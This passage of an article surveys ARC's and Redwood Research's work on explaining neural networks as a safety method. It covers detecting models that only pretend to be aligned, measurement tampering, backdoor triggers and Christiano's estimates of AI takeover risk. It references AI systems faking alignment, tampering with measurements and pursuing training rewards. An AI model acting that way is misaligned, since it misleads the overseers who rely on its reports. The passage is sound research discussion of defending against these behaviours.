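Explanations might help with safety without supporting a complete alignment claim. Redwood Research hoped to compare a weak model that people trust with a stronger one they don't, by searching for explanations of why the two take similar actions. The structure of an explanation might reveal whether the stronger model was only pretending to be aligned, even if no human could understand the explanation.

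Redwood also hoped to use explanations in relaxed adversarial training, in which testers argue from a model's internals that it would misbehave on inputs they can't easily find. This requires a mechanical way to judge the arguments, and Redwood thought an improved form of causal scrubbing might provide one. ARC's estimates of rare failures are meant to serve the same purpose.

Shlegeris, who came to prefer judging methods by practical, or downstream, tasks, gave two examples of such tasks:

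- **Weak-to-strong generalization:** a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels, and researchers try to get it to perform better than the supervisor.
- **Measurement tampering detection:** researchers try to detect when an AI system has made measurements look good without achieving the result they are supposed to measure.

With either task, researchers can compare methods without deciding how much of a model counts as explained.

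ARC had recommended a similar approach in 2022. In its backdoor task, an attacker trains a model to respond abnormally to a hidden trigger, and a defender with clean examples has to recognize inputs that contain the trigger. The defender's job is harder if they must choose a detection method before the attacker chooses how to insert the trigger. Researchers know which inputs contain the trigger, so they can easily tell whether a method works.

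Downstream tasks can also show that a principled method is not yet useful. For example, importance sampling estimated the probabilities of rare outputs better than Hilton and Gabriel Wu's method of recombining activations.

Success on these tasks would still support an alignment claim less strongly than an adequate explanation would. A method that catches backdoors inserted by researchers may fail against a model more capable than those researchers. Relying on the method would mean generalizing from tested cases to untested ones, which ARC's approach is supposed to avoid.

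### Whether the approach is worth pursuing

The mathematician who reviewed ARC's agenda considered its results on random networks solid mathematics but saw no way to get from them to a guarantee for a leading AI model in the few years that may be available. The reviewer also warned that ARC's estimator could advance AI capabilities as much as safety, because it can help train networks. Training with the estimator was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, so that risk is still hypothetical.

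One ARC researcher makes a more modest case, that the work could be worthwhile even if the full plan fails. He wants a formal theory of heuristic arguments that people can convincingly apply to neural networks, and he expects it would be useful for something, as completely reverse engineering a network would be. He still takes several objections seriously, especially false alarms in anomaly detection, very small estimates that get lost in noise, and the difficulty of handling facts learned from data.

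Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 because he thought that existing alignment methods might not be enough. In his view, most current research tries to influence how models generalize from training, prevent them from doing harm, or detect misalignment. He worries that all of these could fail together:

- Very capable models might learn to pursue whatever training rewards, no matter how developers set up the training.
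- Humans might be unable to recognize malicious behavior, even when an AI adviser points it out.
- Developers might detect misalignment but have no good way to fix it.

He estimated a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he called ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan.

The plan depends on two assumptions. Christiano considers it very likely that every computational behavior has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior through training. He estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Including other benefits, he thinks its work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach will fail, he thinks there is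 a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
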